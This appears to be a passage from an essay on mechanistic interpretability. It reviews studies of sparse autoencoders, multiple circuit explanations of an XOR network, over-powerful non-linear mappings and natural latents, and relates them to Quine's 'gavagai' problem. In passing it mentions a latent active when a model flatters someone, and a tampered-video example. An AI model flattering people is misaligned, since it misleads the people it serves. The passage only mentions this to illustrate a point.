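Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find a network's basic features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two autoencoders for another model. They added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some additions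 improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed something. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary of 768 had no similar latent.

Training an autoencoder on the latents of another autoencoder tests whether those latents break down further. One such autoencoder described 49,152 latents in terms of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the simpler latents could pick out the original from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. However, the simpler latents accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the originals, so the analysis was far from complete.

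Suppose a network tracks three colors and three shapes. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination of color and shape. Leask and colleagues attribute such combined latents to the sparsity penalty.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active for a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Number active at once | 2 | 1 |
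| Bits needed to say which are active | log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 |

The smaller dictionary has fewer latents, but the larger one has the lower penalty because it uses fewer at a time. An alternative is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest total description, counting the bits needed for the dictionary itself and for each input. If each latent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the larger dictionary takes 3,000 more bits to describe than the smaller one. It needs about 0.74 fewer bits per input, so its total is shorter after about 4,100 inputs.

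However, the 3.9-bit code lets any two of the six latents be active, although the network is never given an input that is blue and red with no shape. A code limited to one color and one shape needs only 3.2 bits, and the smaller dictionary then gives a shorter total description for any number of inputs. So description length can recover colors and shapes, provided that we search over codes as well as dictionaries. The result also depends on the network's inputs. If every square were blue, every circle red and every triangle green, three latents would be enough, and the data would not distinguish being blue from being square.

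### Several explanations of the same network

An interpreter can ask what procedure a network follows, as well as what its units stand for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual standards pick out one answer, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it.

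| A | B | A or B | A and B | "A or B" but not "A and B" | A but not B | B but not A | One or the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures take three steps if "but not" counts as one step, but the procedure that starts with "A or B" is shorter if we count "not" separately. Their relative length therefore depends on which operations we count as single steps.

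Looking inside the network doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat anything above 0 as "yes", the neuron computes "A or B". If we treat only 2 as "yes", it computes "A and B".

Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can reproduce its behavior without the rest. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, each with 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started from two procedures and found 159 places in the network where one or the other might occur. When they increased the size of each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They doubt that simplicity could single out one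 explanation, and ask why one extra node should be a reason to reject a candidate.

More encouragingly, they found networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations per function, at least up to four functions. Rival interpreters of "gavagai" faced a similar constraint when their rules for different words had to work together. A language model performs far more than four tasks, so its behavior might rule out many more explanations.

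*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests groups of neurons in language models from three families, using ordinary questions and every subset of each group. In these tests, alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

Several explanations can sometimes be true together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a finding that several pathways in the model Llama-2 7B contribute the same answer at the same time. Finding two of these pathways doesn't show indeterminacy, because both contribute. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the circuit an analyst reports can depend on which of several defensible choices the analyst makes, and that the resulting circuits don't perform the same function. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales doesn't apply to these circuits, because they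 differ in more than notation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a good explanation to refer to real parts of the model, trace causes and make testable predictions. Many of the explanations of the XOR network could probably meet these requirements, since each describes real neurons and predicts the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore seems right to add a framework for comparing explanations by their virtues, although the framework would still need a weight for each virtue.

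### When the mapping does the work

In a stricter test, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the proposed procedure predicts. To know what to copy, they need a mapping from activations to the steps of the procedure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this test rules out almost no procedure if the mapping can be as complicated as we like.

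"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any procedure for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that performs the task. The two most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that every layer can produce every possible output. A powerful enough mapping can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the procedure requires, and select a new state that produces the required output. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed and that the network has room for the procedure's steps in the right order.

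The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues used models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned the task. Yet they found perfect mappings for untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The mapping was evidently doing most of the computation. An interpreter of "gavagai" who keeps adding compensating rules does something similar.

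Simpler mappings were more informative. The largest model started to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a complicated mapping fitted almost perfectly at every stage, even before the model could do the task. The simplest non-linear mappings fitted perfectly only later in training, and linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, came close only for the fully trained model. So the complexity of the mapping an interpreter needs is some evidence about whether the network has learned the procedure.

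It is hard to decide how complex a mapping to allow. One answer is to allow only linear mappings, much as Lewis allowed only definitions in terms of natural properties. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks that repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, and researchers who search mostly with linear tools will mostly find linear ones.

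Description length offers a more gradual standard, which Sutter and colleagues mention in connection with probes. It is the number of bits needed to state the correct answers given a network's activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe gains nothing by memorizing the answers, because the bits used to store them count toward the total. The same method could penalize complicated mappings, though the researchers who used it on probes never agreed on how to balance complexity against accuracy.

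### Categories that two systems must share

Despite these results, different systems may have to share some of their categories. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's point that two models of the world can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. They note that people's concepts seem to agree quite well in practice, since babies learn words from a handful of examples. They also note that researchers can often combine parts of different networks. They ask when one observer can be sure that another's model contains one of her own categories.

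Two observers, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a container. The temperature is roughly a natural latent, because we can estimate it well from either region, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

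Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Bob's variable must reflect anything the two observations, X₁ and X₂, have in common, and this includes Alice's variable because she can work it out from either observation. No weaker condition on Alice's variable would guarantee the result. Bob might use X₁ as his variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so X₁ must determine Alice's variable. The same is true of X₂.

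The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails is more common, then repeats the process. The two batches will usually have the same majority, except when the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely at first, her uncertainty about one batch's majority after seeing the other batch averages about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

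An interpreter has some reason to expect familiar categories in an unfamiliar system. Two glimpses of a rabbit, a second apart, have a lot in common, including the animal's color and size. A system that explains how the glimpses are connected has to carry this information, whatever categories it uses.

But the theorem concerns information rather than reference. If temperature in Fahrenheit is a natural latent, so is temperature in centigrade, because each determines the other. Likewise, a variable for the color of the rabbit in view carries the same information as a variable for the color of the rabbit whose stage is in view. Alice can be sure that Bob has a variable from which she can recover hers, but not that he thinks of the world as containing rabbits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly distinguishes the question of whether different methods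 find equivalent representations from the question of whether any finds the true factors, and describes the first as more tractable.

The conditions can also fail, since natural latents don't always exist, and Alice and Bob may disagree in their predictions or in how they divide what they observe. Another weakness is that the approximate version limits only the average uncertainty. Suppose the diamond is missing in one in 10,000 cases where the video looks normal. A viewer's uncertainty about the diamond then averages only 0.0015 bits, so the diamond's presence comes very close to meeting the redundancy condition for those videos. Yet a translation that ignored tampering would fail in exactly the cases the owner cares about.

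### Whether the presumptions carry over

The univocality presumption is easier to defend for the words a model produces than for the neurons inside it. Language models learn from human text, and Chalmers thinks their words arguably inherit their meanings from it. If "rabbit" has one meaning when people use it, it probably has one meaning when a model uses it the same way. Bontly's defense of the presumption relies on children being slow to give a word a second meaning, so it doesn't apply to neurons. If the useful features outnumber the neurons, a network can benefit from using each neuron to represent several of them.

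The homogeneity presumption also looks doubtful inside a model. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for the categories that two early language models, BERT and ELMo, had formed without instruction. Some matched human categories, such as persons, but the models also distinguished large numbers from small ones, a distinction missing from the standard categories. The latents that autoencoders find needn't all stand for things in the world. Chalmers points out that a latent for sycophancy may be active because the model is flattering someone rather than because it is thinking about flattery.

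The Einstein latent is associated with science and Germany, which relate to the man, and with an initial capital E, which relates to his name. An interpreter who presumed that all latents stand for things of one kind would have to decide whether this one stands for a physicist or a word. The presumption gives her no reason to choose either for a system that learned by predicting text, and the latent may well respond to a mixture of the two.

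She can investigate this without assuming anything about kinds, by checking whether the latent is active for "the physicist who proposed general relativity", for Einstein's name in Greek letters, and for a street named after him. The bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to pictures, so it can't have been only about spelling. But Chalmers reports that a method for editing what a model believes treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that some of what looks like knowledge about cheese is tied to the English word. These tests work because a text can mention Einstein without using his name, or use the name for something else. The interpreter has no similar test for rabbits and rabbit stages.
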